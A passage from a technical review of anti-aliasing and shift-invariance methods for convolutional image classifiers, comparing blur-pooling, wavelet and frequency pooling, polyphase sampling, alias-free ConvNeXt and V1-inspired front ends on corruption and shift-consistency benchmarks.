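| with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 73.4 | 51.2 | 58.1% | 6.90% | 91.31% | 77.04% |
| ResNet-101, no filter | – | – | – | – | 89.81% | 77.37% |

The strongest filter lowers mFR by about 12% and mCE by about 4% in relative terms. The three-weight filter achieves most of both reductions, while the two-weight filter reduces both much less.

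Doubling the network's depth, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raises shift consistency by 0.6 points, less than any of the three filters, which raise it by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 points. Depth improves clean accuracy more, by 1.2 points compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the filters. It probably improves accuracy on corrupted images more too. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) measured a corruption accuracy of 40.8% for a standard ResNet-50 and 46.1% for a standard ResNet-101. This 5.3-point difference is about twice the strongest filter's gain in Zhang's tests.

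Blur-pooling improved shift consistency in all nine networks that Zhang tested, not only in ResNet-50. With the five-weight filter, the gains ranged from 1.3 points for MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, to 4.3 points for AlexNet. The effect was largest when the training images were not shifted. A VGG network trained on unshifted CIFAR-10 images gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time, and a seven-weight filter raised this to 98.1%.

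On ImageNet-P, translation improved most, as the theory of aliasing predicts, with 22% fewer flips under the five-weight filter. Flips also fell by 14 to 17% for rotation, scaling and tilt, and by 9 to 13% for noise, blur and snow. They rose only for brightness, by 4%. Changing brightness mostly shifts the overall level of the picture, which a low-pass filter does not change.

### How much of the gain follows from clean accuracy

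A network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. The five-weight filter lowers clean error by 0.88 percentage points and raw corruption error by 2.43. If each point reduction in clean error lowers corruption error by one point, better clean accuracy explains about a third of the gain. If the two errors instead fall in proportion, it explains nearly all of the gain, because clean error falls by 3.7% and corruption error by 4.0%.

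Two of Zhang's networks help decide between these readings. The versions with the [1, 1] and [1, 2, 1] filters have nearly the same clean accuracy, 76.81% and 76.83%, but the [1, 2, 1] network's error rate on corrupted images is 1.2 points lower and its mFR is 4.4 points lower. Clean accuracy can't explain these differences, though chance might, since Zhang gives results for only one network per filter.

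### The baseline problem

In 2021, Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a much better mCE of 70.0, without data augmentation, for a ResNet-50 with filters on the shortcuts, the strided block convolutions and the max-pooling layer. They compared this with 76.7 for the ResNet-50 of Hendrycks and Dietterich and 73.4 for Zhang's best network.

Most of the 6.7-point gap comes from the training code rather than the filters. An unfiltered ResNet-50 trained with the code of Vasconcelos and colleagues scores 71.2, which beats Zhang's filtered network. The effect is clearest for fog, where the published corruption error is 66, their unfiltered network scores 51, and their filtered network scores 50. The training code therefore accounts for 15 of the 16 points.

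The remaining 1.2-point difference in mCE is also an unfair measure of the filters' effect, because the unfiltered network trained for 180 passes through the data and the filtered one for 90. Longer training improved the unfiltered network on clean images, so after 90 passes its mCE would probably have been somewhat worse than 71.2. The closest available substitute for an unfiltered network trained for 90 passes is one with a filter only at the max-pooling layer, since that filter hardly changed clean accuracy. It scored 72.0 after 90 passes, which suggests that the full set of filters lowers mCE by about two points.

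Even that estimate depends heavily on one corruption, frost. The fully filtered network has a corruption error of 62 on frost, compared with 67 to 69 for five partly filtered versions and 69 for the unfiltered network. With a typical frost result, the fully filtered network's mCE would be about 70.4. Each score also comes from one network, the one with the median clean accuracy among three training runs, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

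The ImageNet-C scores therefore cannot show that fewer, better-placed filters beat Zhang's design on corrupted images. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the two designs more directly on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, paintings and sculptures of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photographs. Their design scored highest on both, but by small margins. The unfiltered network scored 24.4% on ImageNet-R and 64.6% on ImageNet-V2, Zhang's design 24.1% and 65.0%, and theirs 25.2% and 65.2%.

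### Which corruptions improve

The first two numeric columns below give Zhang's raw error rates in percent. The other three give corruption errors relative to AlexNet, as Vasconcelos and colleagues list them.

| Corruption | Zhang, no filter | Zhang, five-weight filter | Published ResNet-50 | Vasconcelos, no filter | Vasconcelos, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 68.7 | 64.3 | 80 | 70 | 68 |
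| Shot noise | 71.1 | 66.4 | 82 | 72 | 70 |
| Impulse noise | 74.0 | 69.9 | 83 | 72 | 70 |
| Defocus blur | 61.4 | 60.3 | 75 | 71 | 72 |
| Glass blur | 73.4 | 71.4 | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| Motion blur | 61.4 | 61.6 | 78 | 79 | 82 |
| Zoom blur | 63.9 | 61.3 | 80 | 76 | 75 |
| Snow | 67.8 | 66.8 | 78 | 73 | 72 |
| Frost | 62.1 | 59.8 | 75 | 69 | 62 |
| Fog | 54.6 | 51.8 | 66 | 51 | 50 |
| Brightness | 32.0 | 31.5 | 57 | 53 | 52 |
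| Contrast | 61.3 | 58.1 | 71 | 66 | 66 |
| Elastic distortion | 55.2 | 55.3 | 85 | 81 | 81 |
| Pixelation | 55.2 | 50.8 | 77 | 81 | 81 |
| JPEG compression | 46.3 | 42.8 | 77 | 67 | 66 |

Blur-pooling reduces errors on all three kinds of noise in both studies, as expected, because averaging weakens random noise. If the noise at each position is independent, a weighted average multiplies its standard deviation by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For the two-dimensional versions of Zhang's two-, three- and five-weight filters, that factor is 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27. Broad shapes vary slowly across the image, so averaging weakens them much less. The benefit is smaller inside a network, because earlier convolutions have already mixed neighbouring values and the noise is no longer independent. The five-weight filter suppresses independent noise the most, but it reduced noise errors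 by about 6%, slightly less than the three-weight filter's reduction of about 7%.

Blurred pictures have already lost most of their fine detail, so a low-pass filter has little to remove and may remove detail that the network still needed. Accordingly, performance on motion blur does not improve in Zhang's tests and gets three points worse in those of Vasconcelos and colleagues, where performance on defocus blur also gets slightly worse. Performance on zoom blur nevertheless improves in both studies. Performance on elastic distortion, which stretches parts of the picture, hardly changes in either study, as one would expect, because the distortion moves shapes around without adding much fine detail.

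The two studies report different results for pixelation. Pixelation and JPEG compression both produce blocks with hard edges, which contain high frequencies, so a filter should help. In Zhang's tests, error falls most on these two corruptions, by about 8% each. With the code of Vasconcelos and colleagues, pixelation errors are higher than in the published network, and adding the filters does not change them. The two studies differ in training code and in the number, width and position of the filters, and the figures do not show which of these differences matters.

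Fog and contrast don't fit the simple account well, because they mainly affect low frequencies, yet Zhang's five-weight filter cut errors on both by 5%. One possible reason is that aliasing creates false low-frequency waves, so preventing it can also help the network recognize coarse patterns. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by dividing the frequencies of the test images into 16 bands and deleting one band at a time. After equal training, their filtered network was more accurate than the unfiltered one whichever band was missing. But it was also 0.4 points more accurate on intact images, so some advantage in every band was likely.

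### Wavelet pooling

Several groups have kept the idea of blur-pooling but changed the filter. A wavelet transform splits a row of numbers into two rows of half the length, one smooth and one holding the detail. Applied to both the rows and the columns of a feature map, it yields four maps of a quarter of the size. Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, replaced each pooling step with this transform and kept only the smoothest of the four,

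X_ll = L X Lᵀ,

where the matrix L applies a low-pass filter and keeps every second result. They treated strided convolutions in the same way, running them at stride 1 first. Unlike Zhang's design, theirs has no maximum operation.

The extended version, *WaveCNet* (2021), compares ten wavelets on six networks. Its main robustness score is the mean corruption error over only the three kinds of noise. In ResNet-50, the best wavelet lowers this error by 9 points, from 81.3 to 72.1, but the median across the ten is about 78.2, a drop of only 3. The best wavelet also varies by network, and the best one in ResNet-34 ranks eighth in ResNet-50, so the best score partly reflects choosing the wavelet after seeing the test results. Zhang's five-weight filter has a mean error of about 74 on the same three corruptions, which is better than nine of the ten wavelets. In a VGG network, seven of the ten wavelets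 made errors on noisy images more frequent.

The wavelet results add evidence that the gain on noise does not simply follow clean accuracy. The longest asymmetric wavelet filter lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.0% yet improved its noise score from 81.3 to 79.8. The same happened in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. In the other three networks, including ResNet-101, the filter made both measures worse.

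A control experiment with ResNet-18 suggests that smoothing is only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues also tried averaging the four small maps instead of keeping the smoothest. For the simplest wavelet, Haar, one can work out what this does to a 2 × 2 square of values a, b, c and d. The four maps contain

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2,

and the average of these is a/2. Averaging therefore keeps one value in four, at half strength, with no smoothing at all. This network scored 83.2 on noise, against 80.9 for the version that keeps the smooth map and 89.0 for the ordinary ResNet-18. Smoothing thus accounts for 2.3 of the 8.1 points. The rest must come from something else that the two wavelet networks share, such as the missing maximum operation or a difference in training.

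Removing noise from the input image helped less than changing the network. *WaveCNet* describes a wavelet filter that reduces fine detail in the image and then rebuilds it at full size. This filter lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's noise score by 1.9 points.

### Depth-adaptive blurring

In *Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function*, Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2021) found that deeper feature maps contain a larger share of high frequencies, so they made the blur stronger with depth. Each subsampling step has a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter. The network learns the filter's width σ, which must increase from one step to the next.

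They also replaced the ReLU, which has no upper limit and, they argue, lets high-frequency noise through even when the network blurs its feature maps. Their remedy is to cap large values gradually. Their function equals the ReLU up to a learned threshold α. Above that it follows

α sin(ln(x/α)) + α

until it reaches 2α, where it stays. With α = 9, an input of 10 becomes 9.95, and any input above about 43 becomes 18.

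These are their results for ResNet-101. The corruption figures are raw error rates averaged over 17 corruptions, the usual 15 plus two that the benchmark reserves for tuning. The flip rates cover translation, rotation, tilt and scaling.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Raw corruption error | Raw flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 77.4% | 61.1% | 6.3% |
| Zhang's five-weight filter | 77.4% | 58.5% | 5.2% |
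| Zou and colleagues' adaptive filter | 79.3% | 58.0% | 5.0% |
| Wavelet pooling | 78.2% | 60.9% | 5.5% |
| Depth-adaptive blur and new activation | 81.5% | 56.4% | 4.2% |

Zhang's filter lowers corruption error by 2.6 points on ResNet-101, close to the 2.4 points he measured on ResNet-50, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It also cuts prediction flips under the four geometric perturbations by 17%, the same proportion as in his experiments. Wavelet pooling barely changes average corruption error. It reduces errors on noise but increases them on motion blur, from 60.2% to 65.1%, and on snow, from 66.5% to 69.7%, so testing on noise alone would not show these increases.

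Hossain and colleagues' own method has the lowest corruption error, but its clean accuracy rises by 4.1 points while its corruption error falls by 4.7, so the two gains are hard to separate. They also give no ImageNet-C result for the blur without the new activation function. Their ablation on shifted images suggests the blur alone adds little stability. With an ordinary ReLU, the depth-adaptive filter gave a shift consistency of 91.2%, no better than the 91.3% they measured for Zhang's fixed filter. Combining the adaptive filter with the new activation function gave 94.1%.

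Their baseline is also a reason for caution. Their unfiltered ResNet-101 has a mean error of 60.0% on the standard 15 corruptions, but a standard ResNet-101 has 53.9% in the figures from Grabinski and colleagues. If the second figure is right, a standard ResNet-101 without any filter has a lower error than the best network in the table. The paper also gives two different clean accuracies for the unfiltered network, 77.37% in the main results and 76.37% in the ablation.

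### Aliasing- and artifact-free pooling

Grabinski and colleagues convert the feature map to frequencies and delete those above the new Nyquist limit, instead of applying a short blur filter. Their earlier method, FLC pooling, used a sharp cut-off. This is equivalent to applying a filter whose weights alternate between positive and negative across the whole map, and it leaves ripples around edges. The newer method, aliasing- and spectral artifact-free pooling (ASAP), prevents most of the ripples by gradually reducing the higher frequencies before the cut.

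On ImageNet-C, ASAP raised ResNet-50's corruption accuracy from 40.8% to 50.8%, four times the gain from blur-pooling. ResNet-18 improved from 34.4% to 40.3% with no change in clean accuracy, so its gain cannot be due to better clean accuracy. MobileNetV2 gained only one percentage point on corrupted images and lost 4.5 on clean ones.

Grabinski and colleagues trained one network of each kind with the new pooling, but compared it with weights distributed by PyTorch instead of training their own unfiltered networks. Changing the training code alone can improve results on this benchmark by several points, so part of the ten-point gain may not come from the pooling. The comparison by Vasconcelos and colleagues has the same weakness.

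The CIFAR-10 experiments are better controlled, with the same training settings for every version and five runs each. ASAP raised accuracy on corrupted images by 1.8 points for ResNet-18, 2.8 for a wider ResNet, 3.2 for a ResNet with reordered layers and 0.2 for MobileNetV2. The MobileNetV2 gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

FLC pooling alone produced most of these improvements. The gradual cut-off added another 0.1 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 to 0.5 on ImageNet-C. Removing the aliases therefore matters much more for corrupted images than removing the ripples. Neither method protects much against a strong white-box attack. When an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, ResNet-50's accuracy was 0.07% with ordinary subsampling, 0.53% with FLC pooling and 0.67% with ASAP.

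## Exact shift invariance and why blurring does not reach it

Blur-pooling makes a shift less likely to change a prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same. Exact shift invariance guarantees this for every image and every allowed shift, whatever the network's weights. The simplest way to get it is never to subsample. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without strides on CIFAR-10, and it was exactly invariant and about as accurate as the same network with strides (roughly 80%). This approach is impractical for larger images. *Improving Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Translation Invariant Polyphase Sampling* (Saha and Gokhale, 2024) reports that running a ResNet-18 at full resolution raises the computation in its convolutions from 4 billion to 1,124 billion operations.

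### Label changes that remain after blur-pooling

Azulay and Weiss tested three networks with Zhang's five-weight blur filter. When they shrank a picture, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel, the label still changed in about 15% of cases.

When they moved a crop window instead, how often the predicted label changed depended on how closely the picture resembled the training set. They measured resemblance by comparing the picture's features near the end of a ResNet-50 with those of its ten nearest neighbours among the training images. The label almost never changed for typical pictures. For the least typical, it changed in up to 20% of cases with blur-pooling and nearly 30% without.

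Their explanation is that photographers frame objects in predictable ways. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet is a centred close-up of its face, so a network can fit the training set while being invariant only for faces of about that size. A blur-pooled network's stability on ordinary photographs is therefore partly learned.

### How a ReLU brings aliasing back

Azulay and Weiss start with a network that has no nonlinear layers. A convolution can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in its input but cannot create new ones, so one sufficiently strong blur before subsampling would prevent aliasing in every later layer. Global average pooling would then make the network shift-invariant, because evenly spaced samples of a smooth enough curve have the same average wherever the grid falls.

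A ReLU breaks this argument because it creates frequencies that its input did not contain. For a cosine wave, the result is

max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/π) [⅓ cos 2θ − (1/15) cos 4θ + (1/35) cos 6θ − (1/63) cos 8θ + …].

The series of waves is infinite because the ReLU leaves a sharp corner wherever the input wave crosses zero. Every grid, however fine, is therefore too coarse to represent some of the waves in the series.

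Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, work out how applying a ReLU after subsampling affects a shifted wave. A wave that repeats every 16 pixels is far below the Nyquist limit, so subsampling with stride 2 causes no aliasing for a blur to remove. The subsampled wave repeats every 8 positions, and moving the image by one pixel moves it by half a position. Before the ReLU, the eight values sum to zero with or without the shift. After the ReLU, they sum to 2.41 for the original wave and 2.61 for the shifted one, a difference of 8%.

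The difference comes from the cos 8θ term in the spectrum, which repeats once per position, so all its samples are equal and look like a constant. Moving the wave by half a position reverses the sign of that constant. A later blur cannot undo this, because a low-pass filter leaves constants unchanged. Blurring after the ReLU, as Zhang does, is therefore not enough. It removes the new frequencies that the grid can still represent, but not those that have already aliased to low frequencies.

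When a bias precedes the ReLU, a small difference caused by a shift can determine whether the layer responds at all. In an example adapted from Azulay and Weiss, a row contains one bright pixel of value 1. Filtering it with [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 or, after a one-pixel shift, 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows sum to 8. If the layer then subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. A perfect low-pass filter would not prevent this, because it also gives one tall peak at some shifts and two lower ones at others.

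Azulay and Weiss infer that this mechanism causes the remaining label changes, but they did not isolate its effect. The changes could also come from high frequencies that short blur filters let through, or from new pixels that enter the image as the crop window moves.

### Adaptive polyphase sampling

Chaman and Dokmanić achieve exact invariance without removing any aliases. A layer with stride 2 could keep any of four grids, made up of the even or odd rows and the even or odd columns. Ordinary layers always keep the same one. Moving the feature map by one position moves the contents of each grid onto another grid, so the four sets of values survive and only their order changes. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) uses this fact in three steps:

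1. Split the feature map into its four grids (s² grids for a stride of s).
2. Compute the norm of each grid, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all channels.
3. Keep the grid with the largest norm, and use the same grid on the block's shortcut.

A row of eight numbers that wraps around at its ends has only two grids, the even positions and the odd positions, counting from zero.

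| | Original row | Row moved one step to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Even positions | 0, 1, 0, 0 (squares sum to 1) | 0, 3, 0, 2 (squares sum to 13) |
| Odd positions | 3, 0, 2, 0 (squares sum to 13) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (squares sum to 1) |
| Ordinary stride keeps | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 2 |
| APS keeps | 3, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 2 |

The shift changes the mean of the ordinary output from 0.25 to 1.25, but APS keeps the same four values in the same circular order, moved by one whole position. Convolutions with stride 1 and ReLUs preserve whole-position shifts exactly, so the next APS layer receives the same map, shifted. Global average pooling then discards the position, so the output is identical for every circular shift, even in an untrained network. The proof requires that convolutions wrap around at the edges, feature maps have even width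 at each subsampling step, and no norms tie.

On ImageNet, Chaman and Dokmanić trained ResNet-18 without shifted images and tested it with circular shifts of up to 32 pixels. Ordinary strides gave 80.4% consistency and 64.9% accuracy, a five-weight blur gave 87.9% and 66.9%, and APS gave 100% and 67.1%. Blurring before APS raised accuracy to between 67.4% and 67.6%, depending on the filter, presumably because aliasing still damages the features even when it no longer makes them unstable. Blurring could not improve on 100% consistency, and with the five-weight filter consistency fell to 99.98% because two grids had equal norms in 10 of the 50,000 images.

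Unlike learned stability, this guarantee extends to images that differ from the training data. When the CIFAR-10 test images were turned upside down, consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for a ResNet-18 with the five-weight blur, and from 97.8% to 84.9% for one trained on shifted images. With APS it stayed at 100%. The accuracy gain is less reliable. With shifted training images, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 94.8% on CIFAR-10, while one with APS and a three-weight blur reached 94.4%.

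APS adds no trainable weights, but it increased ResNet-18's time per image from 8.2 to 11.9 milliseconds. APS keeps the grid with the largest norm, but keeping the one with the smallest norm gave the same invariance and almost the same CIFAR-10 accuracy (93.9% against 94.0%).

### Learning how to use the grids

The rule for choosing a grid can also be learned, provided it is consistent. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2022) replaces the norm with a score from a small trainable network. It proves that invariance is preserved if the same network scores every grid and if shifting a grid's contents leaves its score unchanged, because each score then follows the contents from one grid to another. APS is the special case in which the score is the norm.

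Saha and Gokhale mix the grids instead of choosing one. Their layer, translation invariant polyphase sampling (TIPS), outputs

τ₁ · grid₁ + τ₂ · grid₂ + τ₃ · grid₃ + τ₄ · grid₄,

where a small network computes the weights τ separately for each channel. An additional training objective teaches the layer to undo shifts that leave a blank strip at the edge of the map. These are their ImageNet results for ResNet-18:

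| Subsampling | Clean accuracy | Consistency, circular shifts | Consistency, shifts with a blank edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.88% | 80.39% | 82.41% |
| Five-weight blur | 66.85% | 87.88% | 87.43% |
| APS | 67.05% | 100% | 86.39% |
| Learned choice of grid | 67.39% | 100% | 86.17% |
| TIPS | 69.02% | 100% | 87.42% |
| TIPS with five-weight blur | 70.01% | 100% | 87.51% |

TIPS has the best accuracy, but on shifts with a blank edge it is no more consistent than plain blur-pooling. On ResNet-101 it beats blur-pooling on both measures, with 92.9% consistency on such shifts against 90.7%, and 80.2% accuracy against 76.3%. The ResNet-18 accuracies for ordinary strides, blur and APS are identical to those of Chaman and Dokmanić, so they probably don't come from new training runs, and part of the lead of TIPS may come from differences in training.

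The published description of the TIPS layer does not explain its measured 100%. Saha and Gokhale describe the weights as the output of shift-invariant operations on the whole map. A shift therefore moves the contents between grids but leaves each grid's weight unchanged, which violates the condition that Rojas-Gomez and colleagues derived. With weights of 0.7 for the even positions and 0.3 for the odd ones, the row in the APS example would have a mean of 0.55 before the shift and 0.95 after it. A second training term is meant to prevent both equal weights and putting all the weight on one grid. For stride 2, however, its two parts add up to −3 times the norm of the weights, a sum that is lowest when one grid has all the weight.

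Saha and Gokhale attribute instability to pooling layers passing on the largest value in each window. Across 576 trained networks, those whose pooling layers did this more often were less consistent. This cannot be the whole cause, because APS selects the strongest grid and is still exactly invariant to circular shifts.

TIPS requires much more computation, although the TIPS paper calls the overhead "marginal". In the paper's own measurements on ResNet-18, TIPS adds only 5.5% more parameters, but it raises the computation in the convolutions from 4.0 to 41.9 billion operations and triples their running time.

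### Frequency-domain pooling

APS and its successors do not guarantee invariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which a moving camera usually produces. After a half-pixel shift, every grid holds newly interpolated values instead of the old ones. Anti-aliasing methods can handle these shifts if they remove all aliases.

*Frequency Pooling* (Zhang, 2021, not the Zhang who introduced blur-pooling) deletes all frequencies above the new Nyquist limit, as FLC pooling does. A circular shift changes only the phase of each frequency (where its peaks fall), and deleting some frequencies does not affect the phases of the others. Shifting and then pooling therefore gives samples of the same smooth curve as pooling and then shifting, even when the shift is a fraction of a pixel.

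This proof covers one pooling layer and any layers with stride 1 before it. *Frequency Pooling* acknowledges that the property does not extend to several pooling layers, because a ReLU between two of them acts on a map that has shifted by a fraction of a position, which reintroduces aliasing. Even a single layer is slightly inexact when its output has an even width, unless it deletes the frequency exactly at the limit. The paper keeps that frequency in its experiments to preserve accuracy.

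For ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes, consistency was 80.2% with ordinary strides, 82.3% with blur-pooling and 82.6% with frequency pooling. Both pooling methods raised accuracy from 74.4% to about 76.1%. With convolutions that wrap around at the edges, as the theory assumes, consistency was 88.0% with ordinary strides, 87.8% with blur-pooling and 91.0% with frequency pooling.

*Frequency Pooling* also tested a stronger filter on CIFAR-100 that keeps a quarter of the frequencies instead of half. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.9% to 62.6% and left its consistency at about 57%. In two other networks, it lowered consistency as well. More smoothing before subsampling evidently does not remove the remaining instability, which fits the argument that nonlinear layers reintroduce it.

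The paper gives no running times. It implements the pooling as a matrix multiplication because PyTorch's fast Fourier transform was slower than expected.

### Alias-free convnets

Michaeli and colleagues add the missing piece, a nonlinear layer that creates only a limited range of new frequencies. Squaring a cosine gives

cos² θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ,

and nothing more. In general, a polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency at most d times. Their activation function has four steps:

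1. Interpolate the map onto a grid (d + 1)/2 times as fine.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Delete all frequencies above the original limit.
4. Return to the original grid.

For degree 2, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough. The old limit of 0.5 cycles per position becomes 0.33 on the finer grid, and squaring doubles the highest frequency to 0.67. Frequencies above 0.5 reappear between 0.33 and 0.5, where the filter in the third step removes them.

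The finer grid matters even for polynomials. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that raising a perfectly filtered map to any whole power leaves its sum unchanged by a one-pixel shift. This is true for squares but not for cubes. For example, a subsampled wave that repeats every three positions has the values 1, −0.5, −0.5. A one-pixel shift of the image moves the wave by half a position and changes its values to 0.5, 0.5, −1. The cubes sum to 0.75 before the shift and −0.75 after it.

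Michaeli and colleagues modified ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, one step at a time. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, except the last, which is ConvNeXt with APS. All versions use convolutions that wrap around.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial activation | 81.77% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
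| Frequency-domain pooling | 78.99% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Activation before the first pooling | 81.51% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Normalization over the whole layer | 80.66% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid for the activation | 81.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt with APS | 82.11% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

These steps are the closest to a direct test of Azulay and Weiss's explanation. With ideal filters at every subsampling step, about 3% of predictions were still inconsistent, and also preventing aliasing in the activation function removed the remaining inconsistency. The test used polynomial activations rather than ReLUs, which should cause more aliasing because they produce arbitrarily high frequencies.

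Accuracy drops sharply at the third row because ConvNeXt subsamples by a factor of four before its first nonlinear layer, so a filter there amounts to blurring the input image. Adding an activation before the filter lets the network use fine detail before the filter removes it. The new normalization accounts for most of the remaining loss in accuracy. It replaces the original normalization, which scales each position separately, a nonlinear operation that causes aliasing.

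The better method depends on whether the shifts include fractions of a pixel. When an adversary could choose any whole-pixel shift of up to 31 pixels in each direction, ordinary ConvNeXt classified 76.6% of images correctly, ConvNeXt with APS 82.1% and the alias-free network 81.0%. Adding half-pixel shifts lowered accuracy to 73.7% for ordinary ConvNeXt and 79.7% with APS, but did not lower it for the alias-free network. The alias-free network is much slower. It took 418 hours to train on eight graphics processors, compared with 84 for ordinary ConvNeXt and 93 with APS, and it took 9.2 milliseconds to process each image, compared with 1.4 and 1.6.

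### What the guarantees leave out

All the proofs assume circular shifts. In a crop shift, new pixels enter at the edge and can change the norms APS compares. Chaman and Dokmanić tested this case on CIFAR-10 with ordinary zero padding. ResNet-18's consistency was 95.1% with either APS or a five-weight blur, and 96.3% with both.

The guarantee for fractional shifts also assumes ideal interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues argue that camera optics nearly satisfy this assumption, because a lens removes detail too fine for the sensor, but the camera's later processing is nonlinear and can break it. With cruder interpolation and a black border, their network lost its guarantee but still beat the other two by more than four points in the hardest test.

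The guarantees do not cover noise or weather, since a shift-invariant network can still mislabel a noisy image. Noise can also change which grid APS keeps when two grids have similar norms.

Michaeli and colleagues tested whether shift invariance holds on corrupted images by letting an adversary shift ImageNet-C images by fractions of a pixel. As the corruption became more severe, the ordinary and APS networks lost a growing share of their accuracy to these shifts, from 5% to as much as 23%, while the alias-free network lost none. These figures exclude the accuracy lost to the corruption itself.

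Saha and Gokhale report small mCE gains for TIPS. In VGG-19, mCE fell from 81.6 to 81.1 and clean error from 25.8% to 25.1%. In ResNet-18, mCE fell from 84.7 to 83.9 and clean error from 30.2% to 28.7%. A drop of 0.8 in mCE corresponds to less than one percentage point of raw error, so ResNet-18 improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones. The ResNet-18 baseline score is also the one published by Hendrycks and Dietterich, so different training code may explain the gain.

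The five-weight blur lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 3.0 points in the original blur-pooling experiments, although the network's consistency was only 91%. This suggests that filtering improves robustness to corruption more than invariance does, but the networks and training runs differ. Chaman and Dokmanić trained versions of ResNet-18 with APS alone, blur alone and both together, which could separate the two effects, but they did not report ImageNet-C scores for them.

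## How a fixed model of primary visual cortex is built into a network

The alternative to blur-pooling is a VOneNet, a network whose first layers are a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced the design in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They chose V1 because networks whose features resembled it were also harder to attack.

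### Simple and complex cells

A V1 neuron responds only to a small patch of the visual field, called its receptive field. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sorted neurons in cat V1 into simple and complex cells. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes a simple cell as having separate ON and OFF regions in its receptive field. Light in an ON region raises the response and light in an OFF region lowers it, and adding up these effects predicts the response to a new picture fairly well. The regions are usually side-by-side strips, so the cell responds most strongly to an edge or stripe at a particular angle and position.

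A complex cell also responds to edges at one angle, but it has no fixed ON and OFF regions. When a grating (a pattern of regular light and dark bands) slides sideways, a simple cell's response rises and falls, while a complex cell's stays high. The position of the bands within one cycle is the grating's phase, so complex cells are phase-invariant.

### The correlation between V1 match and resistance to attack

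Dapello and colleagues measured how closely a network resembles V1 by using its features to predict the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 images of natural-looking textures and noise. They ran the same images through the network and used partial least squares regression, which condenses thousands of features into a few weighted sums that vary together with the responses, then fits a linear relation to those sums. They fitted the regression on nine tenths of the images, predicted the responses to the rest, and repeated this with different splits until they had predictions for every image. The explained variance is the share of the variation in the responses that these predictions capture.

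They compared this score with accuracy under white-box attack for 30 networks, including three ResNet-50s trained on attacked images (adversarial training). The three attacks used to measure accuracy were very weak. One could change each pixel by at most 1/1020 of its range, a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, and the other two limited the total change across the image.

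Across 30 networks, accuracy under attack correlated strongly with explained variance in V1 responses (r = 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks matched V1 best and contributed to this result, but the correlation among the other 27 was still 0.73. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain the link, because dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

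It is unclear whether a V1-like layer causes the resistance. Adversarial training uses no brain data, yet it produced the three best matches to V1, so resistance could instead lead to V1-like features. Dapello and colleagues also found that their V1 model explains the recordings about equally well with and without its noise, although the noise strongly affects attack resistance. Explained variance therefore doesn't capture everything that affects resistance.

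The evidence of a benefit on corrupted images is weaker. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) added several V1-like components to networks and tested them on a small-image version of ImageNet-C. Only one component, a form of normalization, improved overall accuracy on corrupted images, from 27.8% to 28.3%.

### The Gabor filter bank

The VOneBlock consists of a convolution, a nonlinearity and a noise generator. The convolution slides kernels across the image as any first layer does, but a formula supplies the weights. Each kernel is a Gabor function, a wave that fades with distance from its centre and a standard description of a simple cell's receptive field. Apart from a constant factor,

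G(x, y) = exp(−x′²/(2σₓ²) − y′²/(2σᵧ²)) · cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the image coordinates rotated by the angle θ. *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1*, which reuses the VOneBlock to simulate V1 neurons, lists the five properties that define each channel:

- θ, the orientation, sets the angle of the stripes.
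- f, the spatial frequency, is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle.
- φ, the phase, sets where the stripes fall. With φ = 0 a bright stripe runs through the centre, and with φ = 90° the centre is a boundary between bright and dark.
- σₓ and σᵧ are the widths of the Gaussian envelope across and along the stripes.

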